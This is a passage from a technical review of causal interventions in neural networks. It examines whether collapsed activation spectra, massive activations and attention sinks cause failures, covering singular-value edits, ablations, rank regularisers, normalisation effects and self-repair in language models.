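Projecting out PC1 is a poor test of whether a collapsed spectrum causes a model's failure. Suppose the eigenvalues are 90, 5 and 5, which gives an effective rank of 1.48. Projecting out PC1 raises the effective rank to 2, but it also deletes 90% of the variance. If the failure persisted, the collapse might be harmless, or the edit might have deleted information the network needed. Researchers can instead change the singular values while keeping the singular vectors, remove whatever makes the spectrum uneven, or change the rank during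 training.

### Editing singular values and keeping the directions

In *Before Attention Sinks Form*, Yang and Song (2026) edited singular values to study attention sinks. Each attention head in a language model divides a total weight of 1 among the current token and the earlier ones. An attention sink is a token, usually the first, that receives much of this weight regardless of its content. They count a sink as formed at the first layer where at least half of the heads give the first token more than 0.3 of their attention on average.

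Before editing anything, Yang and Song looked for signs in the spectrum that a sink was about to form. Sinks tend to form at a characteristic layer, so a spectrum could predict them just by revealing the layer it came from. To prevent this, they compared only prompts in the same model and at the same layer. They trained one classifier on the current attention pattern and another on that pattern plus spectral features such as entropy and effective rank. For sinks one layer ahead, adding the spectral features raised average precision from 0.857 to 0.913. Average precision measures how well a classifier ranks positive cases above negative ones.

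The signature is less reliable than this figure suggests. The result pools four models, none of which shows a clear gain by itself. For Qwen3, one of the four, the gain on 372 new prompts was 0.102 for sinks two layers ahead (95% confidence interval −0.035 to 0.223).

For the intervention, let $H$ hold the activations of one prompt, with one row per token, and let $\mu$ be their average. The edit is

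$$H-\mathbf{1}\mu^\top = U\,\mathrm{diag}(\sigma)\,V^\top, \qquad \log\sigma' = \log\sigma+\eta d, \qquad H' = \mathbf{1}\mu^\top+U\,\mathrm{diag}(\sigma')\,V^\top .$$

The vector $d$ contains one number for each of the 32 leading singular values. In two of the three models, it is the average difference in log-spectrum between prompts about to form a sink and prompts further from forming one. $\eta$ sets the strength of the edit. Adding to the logarithm of a singular value multiplies that value by a positive factor, so it stays positive. A final rescaling restores the original sum of squares.

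For example, take singular values of 4 and 2, and let $\eta d$ be 0.2 for the first and −0.2 for the second. The edit changes them to 4.89 and 1.64, and rescaling to keep the sum of squares at 20 gives 4.24 and 1.42. The total variance is unchanged, but the leading direction's share of it grows from 80% to 90%. The average activation and the singular vectors also stay the same.

Yang and Song applied the edit after the layer had computed its attention, so any change in the sink had to arise in later layers. For comparison, they put random vectors $d$ through the same procedure, adjusting $\eta$ each time until the edit moved the activations by a set fraction of their norm, $\lVert H'-H\rVert_F/\lVert H\rVert_F$. This control is stricter than editing along a random direction in activation space, because the random edits also keep the singular vectors and the total variance. It tests whether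 one particular reshaping of the spectrum matters more than others of the same size.

The table gives the difference in later sink strength between an edit along the learned direction $+d$ and one along $-d$. The random edits affect only the p-values.

| Model | Size of edit | Difference in sink strength | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 2.5% | −0.00536 | 0.0615 |
| Qwen2.5 | 5% | −0.00833 | 0.0308 |
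| Qwen2.5 | 10% | −0.01726 | 0.0154 |
| GLM-Z1 | 2.5% | −0.01525 | 0.0308 |
| GLM-Z1 | 5% | −0.02976 | 0.0308 |
| GLM-Z1 | 10% | −0.05022 | 0.0462 |
| GPT-OSS | 2.5% | +0.05625 | 0.0462 |

The effects are small. The study measures sinks by attention weight or by the share of heads, both on a scale from 0 to 1, and the 5% edit in Qwen2.5 made a difference of less than 0.01. The effect was larger in the layer right after the edit, where attention to the first token differed by 0.021 and 48 of 50 prompts moved in the same direction.

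The p-values are multiples of 1/65, which fits a comparison with 64 random directions that also counts the learned edit itself. If so, 0.0308 means that one random direction did at least as well as the learned one, and 0.0154 is the lowest value the test could give. The evidence that these directions are special is therefore moderate at best.

In GPT-OSS, the effect of the learned direction fell only just outside the range that contained 95% of the random directions' effects, −0.05538 to +0.05548. The learned direction's effect was positive on all 30 test prompts, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.050 to 0.063, and Yang and Song had fixed the layer, direction and size of the edit before running those prompts. The narrow interval shows that the effect is consistent across prompts, but a random direction might be equally consistent, so random edits are needed to test whether the learned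 direction differs from a random one. Sinks in GPT-OSS evidently respond to many changes in the spectrum.

The study defines $d$ differently for GPT-OSS, where it separates prompts with strong later sinks from prompts with weak ones. In Qwen2.5 and GLM-Z1, $+d$ moves the spectrum towards that of prompts about to form a sink. If the spectrum caused sinks, the difference should be positive under both definitions, but it was negative in Qwen2.5 and GLM-Z1. As in *Copying Before Suppression*, an effect in the wrong direction shows that the edited quantity influences the output, but it contradicts the simple diagnosis. Yang and Song accept this and call the spectrum a readout of a broader change rather than an axis that leads towards a sink.

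A later breakdown of the GLM-Z1 results supports the same conclusion. The smallest edit gave a difference of −0.053 for prompts at least eight layers away from forming a sink, while the differences for prompts within four layers were small and positive. The spectrum therefore had the most influence well outside the two-to-three-layer window in which it best predicted a sink. However, Yang and Song made this comparison after seeing the data and treat it only as a diagnostic.

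Yang and Song also tried to explain the effect in Qwen2.5. A head's attention to a token depends on how well the current token's query vector matches that token's key vector. They measured the head's preference for the first token by comparing its match with that of its strongest competitor. The change in this preference had the same sign as the change in attention to the first token for 97.7% of prompt-head pairs. But they calculated the preference from the attention weights, as the logarithm of the ratio of the first token's weight to its strongest competitor's. That ratio nearly always falls when the first token loses weight, so the agreement adds little evidence about the mechanism.

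Yang and Song also applied the GPT-OSS edit one or two layers earlier and measured the result at the original layer. The spectrum along $d$ changed 96 to 100% as much as when that layer was edited directly, and the activations moved slightly further. However, they moved in a different direction, with a cosine similarity to the direct edit of 0.81 when the edit was one layer earlier and 0.65 when it was two layers earlier. The effect on the sink in the next layer largely disappeared or changed sign. A similar change along $d$ was therefore not enough to reproduce the effect, which agrees with Plattner and colleagues' finding that the directions mattered and the entropy did not.

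An edit that keeps the singular vectors also changes more than the spectrum's shape, because raising the leading singular value amplifies whatever the leading direction encodes in that prompt. The random vectors $d$ don't control for this, because they rescale the same directions in other proportions. A complementary control would combine the edited singular values with different singular vectors, much as Acharya and colleagues did with their fake matrices. Its drawback is that replacing the singular vectors moves the activations much further.

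### Removing the source of an uneven spectrum

In language models, an uneven spectrum often comes from a single token. A few coordinates of the first token's activation can grow to thousands of times the typical size, and researchers call these massive activations. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) links them to attention sinks and to compression valleys, which are runs of middle layers where the entropy of the activations drops sharply before recovering.

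The link to compression follows from a short calculation. Let $x_0$ be the first token's activation, $M$ its squared length, and $R$ the sum of the squared lengths of all the other tokens. The squared leading singular value of a matrix $X$ is the largest value of $\lVert Xv\rVert^2$ for any unit vector $v$. Choosing $v$ along $x_0$ gives a lower bound:

$$\sigma_1^2 \;\ge\; \sum_i \left(\frac{x_i\cdot x_0}{\lVert x_0\rVert}\right)^2 = M+\alpha R, \qquad p_1 \;\ge\; \frac{M+\alpha R}{M+R}.$$

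Here $p_1$ is the leading direction's share of the sum of squares, and $\alpha$, which ranges from 0 to 1, measures how closely the other tokens' vectors line up with $x_0$. Suppose a prompt has 128 tokens and the first token's vector is 100 times as long as each of the others. Even if the others are all perpendicular to it ($\alpha = 0$), $p_1$ is at least 10,000/10,127, or 98.7%, and the effective rank is at most 1.14.

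The activations of the other 127 tokens could still point in 127 different directions. A very low entropy in the middle layers may therefore reflect the large norm of one token's activation rather than less variety among the rest. Leaving the first token out of the matrix would solve this problem, but centring doesn't, because the average contains only 1/128 of the outlier. In Pythia 410M, the bound nearly matched the measured values in the compressed layers, so the massive activation accounts for almost all of the measured compression there.

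In LLaMA3 8B, the massive activation comes from the first layer's feed-forward block. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues then deleted that block's contribution to the first token, kept the contribution from attention, and let the rest of the network run. The first token's hidden vector stayed within twice the length of the others. Entropy remained at 0.4 to 0.5 bits instead of falling to 0.02. The sink rate, which is the share of heads giving the first token at least 0.3 of their attention on average, fell to zero from between 0.85 and 1.0.

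The theorem already guarantees that a massive activation compresses the spectrum, and the ablation adds that nothing else in LLaMA3 8B was keeping the entropy that low. The disappearance of the sink is more informative because the theorem does not cover attention. Together, the two results support the view that the feed-forward contribution causes both the compression and the sink. They do not show that compression causes sinks, although a researcher who saw the two together could easily have concluded that it does.

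Some models build the massive activation in several steps. In Pythia 410M and Qwen2 7B, Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues reduced the compression by deleting one step's contribution, but had to delete every step's contribution to eliminate it. A researcher who tested a single layer in these models would have underestimated the role of massive activations.

The timing in another model complicates the link to sinks. Yang and Song tracked 50 prompts in Qwen3-8B and found that a sink formed at block 3 for 10 prompts and at block 7 for the other 40. An extreme activation, at least 10,000 times the median, first appeared at block 6 for all 50. The 10 early sinks formed three blocks before that, so they did not require an activation that extreme. A smaller outlier might still have contributed, since lower thresholds detected moderate outliers before block 6.

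Li (2026), in *Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning*, removed the massive activation more directly. In each of three models, Li identified the three coordinates with the largest values and clamped them to zero or to their median for that layer, at every point between layers. The table gives the average attention to the first token.

| Model | Before clamping | After clamping |
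|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.675 | 0.049 |
| GPT-2 | 0.547 | 0.550 |
| Pythia-410m | 0.640 | 0.713 |

The sink almost vanished in Llama-3-8B, while attention to the current and previous tokens hardly changed. The sink remained in GPT-2 and Pythia-410m, and Li concludes that the mechanism depends on the architecture. Llama encodes token positions by rotating the query and key vectors, and it uses RMSNorm, which rescales each activation without subtracting its average. The other two models use LayerNorm, which subtracts the average. This explanation is plausible, but the three models also differ in size, training data and much else, and only one has the Llama design.

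Clamping also badly damaged all three models, raising their losses from between 3.2 and 3.8 to between 8.3 and 14.1. Guessing uniformly over the vocabulary would give a loss of about 11 to 12, so the worst result was worse than uniform guessing. Damage alone probably doesn't explain why Llama's sink vanished, because GPT-2 and Pythia-410m kept theirs. Even so, the experiment measured attention in models that no longer predicted text properly, and it used only eight sequences.

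Clamping three random coordinates raised the loss by at most 0.18. However, this control changes the activation far less than the main edit does, because massive coordinates are 1,000 to 10,000 times larger than typical ones. A random change of the same length as the main edit would test whether Llama's sink depends specifically on the three massive coordinates or disappears after any change that large.

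The results for Pythia-410m are compatible. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues reported that the compression disappeared after they deleted every step, while Li measured attention, not the entropy of the activations. In that model, compression could depend on the massive coordinates while the sink depends on something else. If so, a diagnosis that treats sinks and compression as one phenomenon would hold for LLaMA3 8B but fail for Pythia-410m.

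Upstream ablations have also been tried on networks without ordinary attention. Balasubramanian (2026), in *All Routes Lead to Collapse*, studied Mamba, which carries information forward in a running state and has an input-dependent gate that controls how strongly each token writes to that state. The paper reconstructs weights for how much each position draws on earlier ones, analogous to attention weights. Replacing the gate's values with their average at each position removed the concentration of these weights on a few tokens. Some flattening was expected, since the gate is part of the formula for the weights. The paper also measured the ablation's effect on concentration rather than rank, so the result doesn't establish that the gate causes the activations to collapse, despite the paper's title.

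Attention sinks and compression valleys are not failures in themselves. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues found that the compressed middle layers give the best results on embedding tasks, which use a model's activations as summaries of a text. In *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue that sinks are useful and that weakening them works better than eliminating them. Their method masks some coordinates of the input to attention, chosen by the size of the normalisation weights. It raised the average score of a fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on five tests from 64.4 to 64.9. This partial reduction produced only a small gain, but Li's much harsher edit ruined the model.

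The ablations therefore show where two spectral patterns come from, but not whether either one causes errors. To test a failure the same way, a researcher would remove the massive activation and measure the failure rate along with the sink rate. The damage in Li's experiment suggests this would be difficult, because the edited model might fail for new reasons.

### Changing rank during training

Low rank may also harm a network by making it harder to train. Research on this question predates most work on language models. In reinforcement learning, Gulcehre and colleagues found in *An Empirical Study of Implicit Regularization in Deep Offline RL* that the correlation between low rank and poor performance depended on which training settings they sampled. Each setting changes many things besides rank, so comparing settings can't isolate the effect of rank.

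Another approach adds a term to the training loss that rewards a higher rank. Hofmann and Mäder (2026), in *Force without transmission*, tried this on language models with 9 to 11 million parameters and 12 or 24 blocks. Each block normally adds its output to its input through a skip connection, which keeps the tokens distinct. Hofmann and Mäder multiplied the input carried by this connection by a factor $\alpha$, which they lowered from 1 to 0.02 during training. Attention then repeatedly averaged the tokens until their activations pointed in nearly the same direction.

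The collapse seriously harmed performance. The collapsed models had losses of 7.55 to 7.63, hardly better than the 7.64 of a model that predicts from token frequencies alone. Healthy models trained on the same data had losses 1.73 to 1.94 lower.

Hofmann and Mäder measured the collapse by the stable rank of the centred activations in the last block. From this they defined $Q = \sqrt{\text{stable rank}-1}$, which is zero when every token lies along one direction. They then compared two added losses:

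$$R_{\text{penalty}} = 1-\frac{Q^2}{d-1}, \qquad R_{\text{hinge}} = \max(0,\; s_0-Q),$$

where $d$ is the activation dimension and $s_0$ is the value of $Q$ in a healthy network. The penalty depends on $Q^2$, so its gradient shrinks towards zero as the collapse becomes complete. The hinge depends on $Q$ itself, and its gradient with respect to the activations stays about the same size. A third added loss penalised similarity between pairs of tokens.

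The researchers saved eight collapsed networks and trained copies of each for 4,000 more steps. They counted the rank as recovered once it reached half its healthy value.

| Treatment | Networks whose rank recovered |
|---|---|
| None | 0 of 8 |
| Penalty, at standard or fourfold strength | 0 of 8 each |
| Hinge, at standard or fourfold strength | 0 of 8 each |
| Token-similarity loss | 0 of 8 |
| Raising $\alpha$ gradually back to 1 | 8 of 8 |
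| Setting $\alpha$ at once to 0.1 | 2 of 8 |
| Setting $\alpha$ at once to 0.3 | 7 of 8 |
| Setting $\alpha$ at once to 0.6 | 8 of 8 |

A replication with ten new networks gave the same result for the added losses and the gradual restoration. Weakness does not explain why the added losses failed. The hinge's gradient was about 9% as large as that of the ordinary training loss, and even a hinge ten times as strong, exempt from the usual cap on gradient size, did not restore the rank.

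Hofmann and Mäder attribute the failure to weak gradients where they are most needed. To make tokens distinct again, attention has to stop averaging them, which requires changes to the query and key weights. But when all tokens are alike, attending to a different one doesn't change the output, so the training loss gives those weights almost no gradient. In 17 of 18 collapsed networks, this gradient was below $10^{-6}$ in every block, compared with 0.03 to 0.05 in healthy ones. The hinge's gradient was strong near the input but almost absent near the output, where the collapse becomes complete. The hinge restored some variety among the tokens in the first block, but the later blocks averaged it away.

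Setting $\alpha$ back to 1 raised the gradient on the query and key weights by a factor of about ten million before any further training. In most networks the rank was still low at that moment, so the recovery came mainly from the training that followed. The networks collapsed at a skip connection strength $\alpha$ of 0.02 to 0.03, but during the gradual restoration none recovered until $\alpha$ reached at least 0.25.

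The added loss terms never restored the rank, so they can't show whether low rank caused the high loss. Restoring the skip connection raised the rank and improved the loss, but it also changed how information and gradients pass through every block. Those changes could have improved the loss, with the higher rank as a by-product.

A network can regain a normal rank and still perform worse than a healthy one, so measuring rank alone cannot establish that a network is repaired. The 42 networks that recovered their rank after the skip connection was restored all finished with a loss 0.21 to 0.56 above that of a healthy network at the same step. Some of this gap may reflect the training time lost during the collapse. In a separate experiment, Hofmann and Mäder left the skip connection intact and lowered the rank by multiplying the learning rate by 16 for 200 steps. All eight networks then recovered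 their rank without treatment, but their losses finished 0.86 to 1.04 above those of copies trained without the learning-rate increase.

An added loss can work when the network is still able to learn from it. In *SPHERE*, Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained simulated robots on a sequence of tasks, a setting in which agents often become worse at learning new tasks as training goes on. Their agent chose its actions with a mixture of experts, a network in which a gate selects a few subnetworks (here 2 of 10) for each input. The paper attributes the decline in learning to a drop in the effective rank of the empirical neural tangent kernel, a matrix that describes how a training step on one input changes the outputs for others. A low effective rank means training can change the outputs in only a few independent ways.

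That matrix is too expensive to use directly in training, so SPHERE acts on the activations instead. It collects the features of all the experts, weights them by the gate, and forms their uncentred covariance matrix $A$. The added loss is

$$\left\lVert A-\frac{\mathrm{Tr}(A)}{m}I\right\rVert_F^2 = \sum_{i=1}^{m}(\lambda_i-\bar\lambda)^2,$$

where $\lambda_i$ are the eigenvalues of $A$, $\bar\lambda$ is their average and $m$ is their number. Eigenvalues of 9 and 1 give a penalty of 32, and eigenvalues of 5 and 5 give zero. At one checkpoint, the effective rank of $A$ correlated with that of the kernel at 0.846, which supports using one as a stand-in for the other.

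On HumanoidBench, a set of tasks for a simulated humanoid robot, the average success rate over five training runs was 0.36 ± 0.08 without the regulariser and 0.54 ± 0.12 with it. The kernel's effective rank also stayed higher during training with the regulariser. Applying it to every hidden expert layer instead of only the last gave 0.42, so pushing more of the network towards an even spectrum worked less well. Applying it to each expert separately gave 0.40, which suggests that much of the benefit comes from reducing correlations between experts.

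These results show that the regulariser improves success, but not that the increase in rank is the cause. The penalty changes which features the network learns and how the experts divide the work, and either change could improve success while also raising the rank. The penalty also depends on the size of the activations. Halving every feature divides the eigenvalues by 4 and the penalty by 16 but leaves the effective rank unchanged, so some of the benefit could come from smaller activations. Luo and colleagues compared SPHERE with layer normalisation, which limits the size of activations, and SPHERE achieved higher success. Smaller activations therefore probably don't explain the whole gain, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of rank.

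Reversing the sign of such a penalty, so that training rewards an uneven spectrum, would also be inconclusive. A fall in success would show that the two forms of the penalty have opposite effects, but the reversed form would also change the features, their size and the correlations between experts. Dividing the penalty by the squared trace of $A$ would remove its dependence on size. Researchers could then compare the rank-raising form with regularisers that change the features by a similar amount without changing the rank. If only the rank-raising form improved success, the evidence that low rank had impaired learning would be much stronger.

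## Side effects of activations the network never produces

An edit can produce an activation unlike any the network computes on natural inputs. Later layers then process values that never occurred in training, so their output may reveal little about how the network normally fails. Edits along a leading direction are especially likely to cause this problem. The activation's component in that direction is usually large, so removing it changes the activation substantially, and later layers may depend on the component having its usual value.

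### Replacing PC1 in eight language models

In an appendix to *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) found that PC1 held 70 to 99.9% of the variance in the middle layers of ten language models, mostly because of massive activations. In Pythia-1.4B, the component along PC1 correlated with the activation's length at more than 0.999, so removing PC1 there mostly changes that length.

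They edited the middle layer of eight models in four ways. The first two edits replaced the PC1 component with its overall mean or with its mean at the same token position, so a text's fifth token received the average for fifth tokens. The other two removed the second principal component (PC2) and five random directions, respectively. The table gives the unedited loss in nats per token and the change in loss after each edit. Raising $e$ to the loss gives the perplexity.

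| Model | Unedited loss | Change with PC1 at overall mean | With PC1 at position mean | With PC2 removed | With a random direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 3.929 | +0.799 | +0.004 | +0.290 | +0.009 |
| Pythia-160M | 3.975 | +0.223 | +0.079 | +0.022 | +0.011 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 3.149 | +0.545 | +0.143 | +0.025 | +0.013 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 2.968 | +0.411 | +0.303 | +0.078 | +0.001 |
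| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.600 | +2.010 | 0.000 | +0.147 | −0.001 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 2.578 | +5.865 | +1.859 | −0.003 | +0.007 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 3.004 | +0.184 | +0.003 | −0.023 | +0.001 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 2.759 | +0.330 | +0.002 | −0.094 | 0.000 |

In Llama, using the overall mean raised the loss from 2.600 to 4.610 (perplexity from about 13 to 100), while using the position mean had no measurable effect. This is because PC1 in this model mainly separates the first token from all the others. When Delisle and Tan left out the first position and recomputed PC1, its share of the variance fell from 96.6% to 2.9%.

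Replacing a component with its mean over all tokens usually disturbs the network less than projecting the component out, but the mean can itself be a value the network never produces. Suppose a text has 100 tokens, and the component is 1,000 at the first token and 0 at the rest. The mean is 10, so the edit removes 99% of the first token's component and gives every other token a component it never has.

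The Llama result shows only that variation in PC1 after the first position hardly matters for predicting these texts. Llama's tokeniser puts the same marker at the start of every text, and a token's activation depends only on that token and earlier ones. The first activation is always identical, so using the position mean doesn't change it. The result is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that PC1 carries no information about the particular text.

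GPT-2 gives a better test because the texts it was run on begin with different tokens. Substituting the position mean raised its loss by only 0.004, compared with 0.799 for the overall mean. The model evidently needs a large PC1 component at the first position, but the exact value matters little.

Replacing the PC1 component with its overall mean raised Qwen's loss from 2.578 to 8.443. Using the mean for each position instead avoided about two thirds of that increase, but the loss still reached 4.437. One explanation is that the PC1 component depends on the text and later layers use this information. The position mean may also be unnatural in this model. Leaving out the first position barely changes PC1's share of Qwen's variance (99.9% to 99.7%), so other tokens must have extreme values too. If one text in twenty has a component of 1,000 at a given position and the others have 0, the position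 mean is 50, which matches none of the texts. A better test would use separate averages for tokens with and without a massive activation.

Pythia-6.9B is at the opposite end of the range from Llama. Using the position mean still caused about three quarters as much damage as using the overall mean, so position explains little of PC1's role in Pythia.

Removing a random direction changed the loss by at most 0.013 in any model, but that edit is too small to be a fair control. The PC2 edits are more informative, although they are also smaller than the PC1 edits. Removing PC2 raised the loss by 0.290 in GPT-2 but lowered it by 0.094 in Gemma-2-9B. Editing a leading direction can therefore improve a model's ordinary predictions, and if a failure rate falls after such an edit, that general improvement could be the cause.

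These results also help reconcile two claims about massive activations. *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* (Fahradyan, Ali and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 study by Sun and colleagues in which setting massive activations to zero badly harmed models but setting them to their mean had little effect. That mean was taken over massive activations in different samples, so it resembles the position mean more than the overall mean.

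### Removing PC1 early and restoring it later

Delisle and Tan also removed PC1 from the output of an earlier feed-forward block and let the model continue. In some runs, they put the original PC1 component back at the middle layer. If the loss had risen only because later layers lacked that component, restoring it should have brought the loss back to normal.

| Model and edited block | Unedited | PC1 removed | PC1 removed, then restored |
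|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, block 1 | 2.600 | 10.910 | 10.819 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, block 10 | 2.600 | 2.600 | 2.600 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, block 3 | 2.579 | 10.111 | 10.381 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, block 4 | 2.579 | 2.703 | 2.581 |
| Pythia-1.4B, block 3 | 3.149 | 3.806 | 3.808 |
| Pythia-6.9B, block 4 | 2.969 | 3.209 | 3.028 |

Removing PC1 from block 1 of Llama left the model little better than uniform guessing, which would give a loss of about 11.8. Restoring the component at block 16 barely reduced the loss. The blocks in between had run without it, and their outputs had changed the activation along other directions. The restored activation combined a normal PC1 component with an abnormal remainder, so it was probably off-distribution too. In Qwen, restoring PC1 after the edit to block 3 slightly increased the loss.

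One likely cause is the loss of attention sinks between the edit and the restoration. Li found that clamping three massive coordinates almost eliminated the sink in Llama-3-8B. Delisle and Tan's losses don't test this explanation directly, but the timing is consistent with it.

In Qwen's block 4, by contrast, removing the component raised the loss by 0.124, and restoring it reduced the increase to 0.002. The blocks between removal and restoration therefore worked well without it, and the harm arose later. In Pythia-6.9B, restoration reversed about three quarters of the increase. A restoration test can narrow down where a model uses a component, but a failed restoration doesn't show that the component was irrelevant, because the damage may already have spread to other directions.

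### Normalisation magnifies what remains

Most language models normalise an activation before each attention or feed-forward unit processes it, so removing one component also changes the size of the others. RMSNorm divides an activation by the root-mean-square of its coordinates. For the activation (10, 1, 1), the divisor is

$$\sqrt{\frac{10^2+1^2+1^2}{3}} = 5.83,$$

which gives (1.71, 0.17, 0.17). Removing the first component leaves (0, 1, 1). The divisor drops to 0.82, and the result is (0, 1.22, 1.22). The edit didn't touch the last two coordinates, but the next unit receives them about seven times larger.

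Removing a component that holds a share $p$ of the activation's squared length magnifies the rest by a factor of $1/\sqrt{1-p}$. The factor is 10 for a share of 99% and about 32 for 99.9%. Attention can amplify this further because its scores multiply a vector from one token by a vector from another. In the toy example, the part of the score that comes from the last two coordinates grows about sevenfold if the edit affects one token and about 51-fold if it affects both.

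LayerNorm also subtracts the average of the coordinates, so changing one coordinate can reverse the sign of every output. For example, it turns (10, 1, 1) into (1.41, −0.71, −0.71), but setting the first coordinate to zero gives (0, 1, 1), which it turns into (−1.41, 0.71, 0.71). In a real model the average covers hundreds or thousands of coordinates, so changing one usually shifts it much less, although a massive activation can still have a noticeable effect.

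Removing PC1 shortens the activation, so RMSNorm enlarges the remaining coordinates. A matched random control has the opposite effect. In high dimensions, a random vector is nearly perpendicular to the activation, so subtracting one makes the activation longer. If the activation's squared length is 102 and the random vector's is 100, the result has a squared length of about 202, and RMSNorm shrinks the original coordinates by a factor of 1.4. To separate the effect of losing PC1 from the effect of rescaling, a researcher could replace the PC1 component with one of equal length along a random direction, which would keep RMSNorm's divisor almost constant.

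Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, show how normalisation can hide the effect of an edit. They removed single attention heads and followed the logit of the correct next token, which is the model's score for that token before conversion to a probability. Let $S$ and $S'$ be the final normalisation divisors before and after the edit, and let $\Delta D$ be the change in the head's own contribution to the logit. If nothing else changes, then

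$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'}-1\right)\text{logit}+\frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta D .$$

Suppose the correct token has a logit of 15, the head contributes 0.3 of it, and the edit lowers the divisor so that $S/S' = 1.02$. Removing the head lowers the logit by 0.306, but the rescaling raises it by 0.3. The head looks unimportant because the logit falls by only 0.006.

Rushing and Nanda studied one head in the last layer of Pythia-160M on the tokens where it contributed most. The divisor fell on 90.66% of these tokens when they replaced the head's output with its output on another text, on 98.75% when they used the average, and on all of them when they used zero. Setting another head's output in that layer to zero sometimes raised the logit of the correct token, even though the head had been supporting that token. Across several models, they estimate that rescaling makes up for roughly 30%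 of a removed head's contribution. They treat this figure as a rough guide because they had to cap extreme values to calculate it.

Rushing and Nanda suggest holding the divisor at its original value during the edit. In the toy example, this gives (0, 0.17, 0.17) and prevents the magnification. However, this output has a root-mean-square of only 0.14, which is also unnatural because RMSNorm normally gives its output a root-mean-square of 1 before any learned scaling. Running the test with and without a fixed divisor would show how much the conclusion depends on rescaling.

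Removing a large component can also change which neurons are active. For example, a neuron might add two inputs and output the sum if it is positive, or zero otherwise. If the inputs are 100 and 3, the second must fall by more than 103 to switch the neuron off, but if an edit sets the first to zero, a fall of just over 3 is enough. Fahradyan and colleagues prove a general version of this result for networks made of such neurons, assuming the neurons' other weights don't cancel the effect of the large coordinate.

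In a small GPT model trained on Shakespeare, researchers counted how many neurons could switch state within a small neighbourhood of each input. Setting the four largest activations to zero raised the average count from 11.65 to 43.09 and lowered accuracy from 63.48% to 25.98%. Setting four random activations to zero left both almost unchanged, though that edit was also far smaller. The largest activations therefore seem to keep many neurons in a fixed state, so a researcher who removes them tests a network whose neurons respond differently to the remaining activations.

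### Compensation by later layers

Later layers can also make up for a missing component, which researchers call self-repair. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied this in *The Hydra Effect*, using a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model and 1,209 factual prompts. They replaced the output of one attention layer with its output on other prompts, then measured how much each later layer contributed to the logit of the model's original answer.

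Compensation took two forms. Another attention layer sometimes contributed more than before, and late feed-forward blocks that normally lowered the logit lowered it less. Suppose one component adds 1 to a logit and a later block responds by subtracting 0.7. Removing the first component also removes the block's response, so the logit falls by only 0.3. In the middle layers, where compensation was strongest, the two effects together restored about 70% of the drop in the logit. The model was trained without dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training, so dropout can't explain the compensation.

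Rushing and Nanda extended this work to single heads and ordinary text. They found self-repair in several model families, but it was incomplete and varied greatly between tokens, sometimes exceeding the original contribution. A few neurons often did much of the repair. In Llama-7B, the most effective neuron made up for at least 10% of one head's contribution in over 40% of the cases they examined. Different prompts involved different neurons, so disabling a fixed set of "repair neurons" would not remove the problem.

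More recent measurements show that compensation depends on how much is removed. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) removed ten information-retrieving heads from Pythia-410M, one at a time. The net response of backup heads grew with each removal, while heads that normally suppress copied tokens did so less and less, until they almost stopped. Cutting only the direct connection from the removed heads to selected backup heads did not produce the backup response, so the backup heads must respond to wider changes in the network, not just to the loss of that input.

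*Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) compared removing blocks from an image model with control edits of the same size and position that were unrelated to what the block had computed. Compensation depended on the block's content, not the size of the edit. This is evidence against the idea that compensation is only a generic response to large edits, at least in that model.

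The effect of an edit also depends on which layer is edited. *Is One Layer Enough?* (2026) skipped, repeated or swapped layers in models that make predictions from tables of data. In TabPFN(2.5), performance sometimes dropped sharply right after the edit and then recovered in later layers, but it typically didn't recover from edits to early layers.

These experiments removed heads, blocks or layers, so their figures don't carry over to an eigen-direction. But they do show that a null result needs careful interpretation. If later layers replace 70% of what an edit removed, a direction that contributes to a failure will appear to have only 30% of its normal effect. The amount of apparent repair may also depend on the replacement value. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) treats zero and the dataset average as different doses along the same direction and measures how the total effect changes with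 the dose. A researcher can try several replacement values to see whether the apparent repair holds for each one.

### How mixing components leaves the natural region

In *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (ICLR 2026), Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) explain why off-distribution activations are so common. Their argument starts with two natural activations, $(r, 0)$ and $(0, r)$, in a disc of radius $r$ centred at zero. Taking the first coordinate from $(r, 0)$ and the second from $(0, r)$ gives $(r, r)$. These two values occur naturally on their own but never together, because $(r, r)$ is $r\sqrt2$ from the centre, outside the disc.

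They prove that exchanging coordinates always gives a point in the natural region only if every value of one coordinate can occur with every value of the others. Among convex regions (those with no dents or holes), only a box aligned with the axes meets this condition, which rules out discs, balls and tilted boxes.

The same argument applies to eigen-directions, because they are another set of perpendicular axes. Components along them can still restrict each other even though they are uncorrelated. For example, if points are spread evenly over a disc of radius $r$ centered at the origin, their coordinates are uncorrelated, but when one is close to $r$ the other must be close to zero.

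Mean replacement is safer than exchange in this example because setting one coordinate to zero keeps the point in the disc. But it fails if the natural activations form a ring of radius 1, because it moves (0.8, 0.6) to (0, 0.6), inside the ring, where the network produces no activations.

Grant and colleagues also measured the problem in language models for three interventions: adding the average difference between two conditions, replacing activations with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction of them, and exchanging values along directions learned by distributed alignment search. They used the earth mover's distance, which is the average distance that points in one set must move to match those in another. For all three methods, edited activations were further from natural ones than two sets of natural activations were from each other, even when accuracy on the intended task was high.

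### Harmless and pernicious cases

An unnatural activation does no harm if its unnatural part has no effect on the rest of the network. Suppose the next layer multiplies the activation $h$ by a weight matrix $W$, and the edit adds an unnatural part $v$ for which $Wv = 0$. Then $W(h+v) = Wh$, so $v$ doesn't change the output. In a residual network, this has to hold for every later unit that receives the activation.

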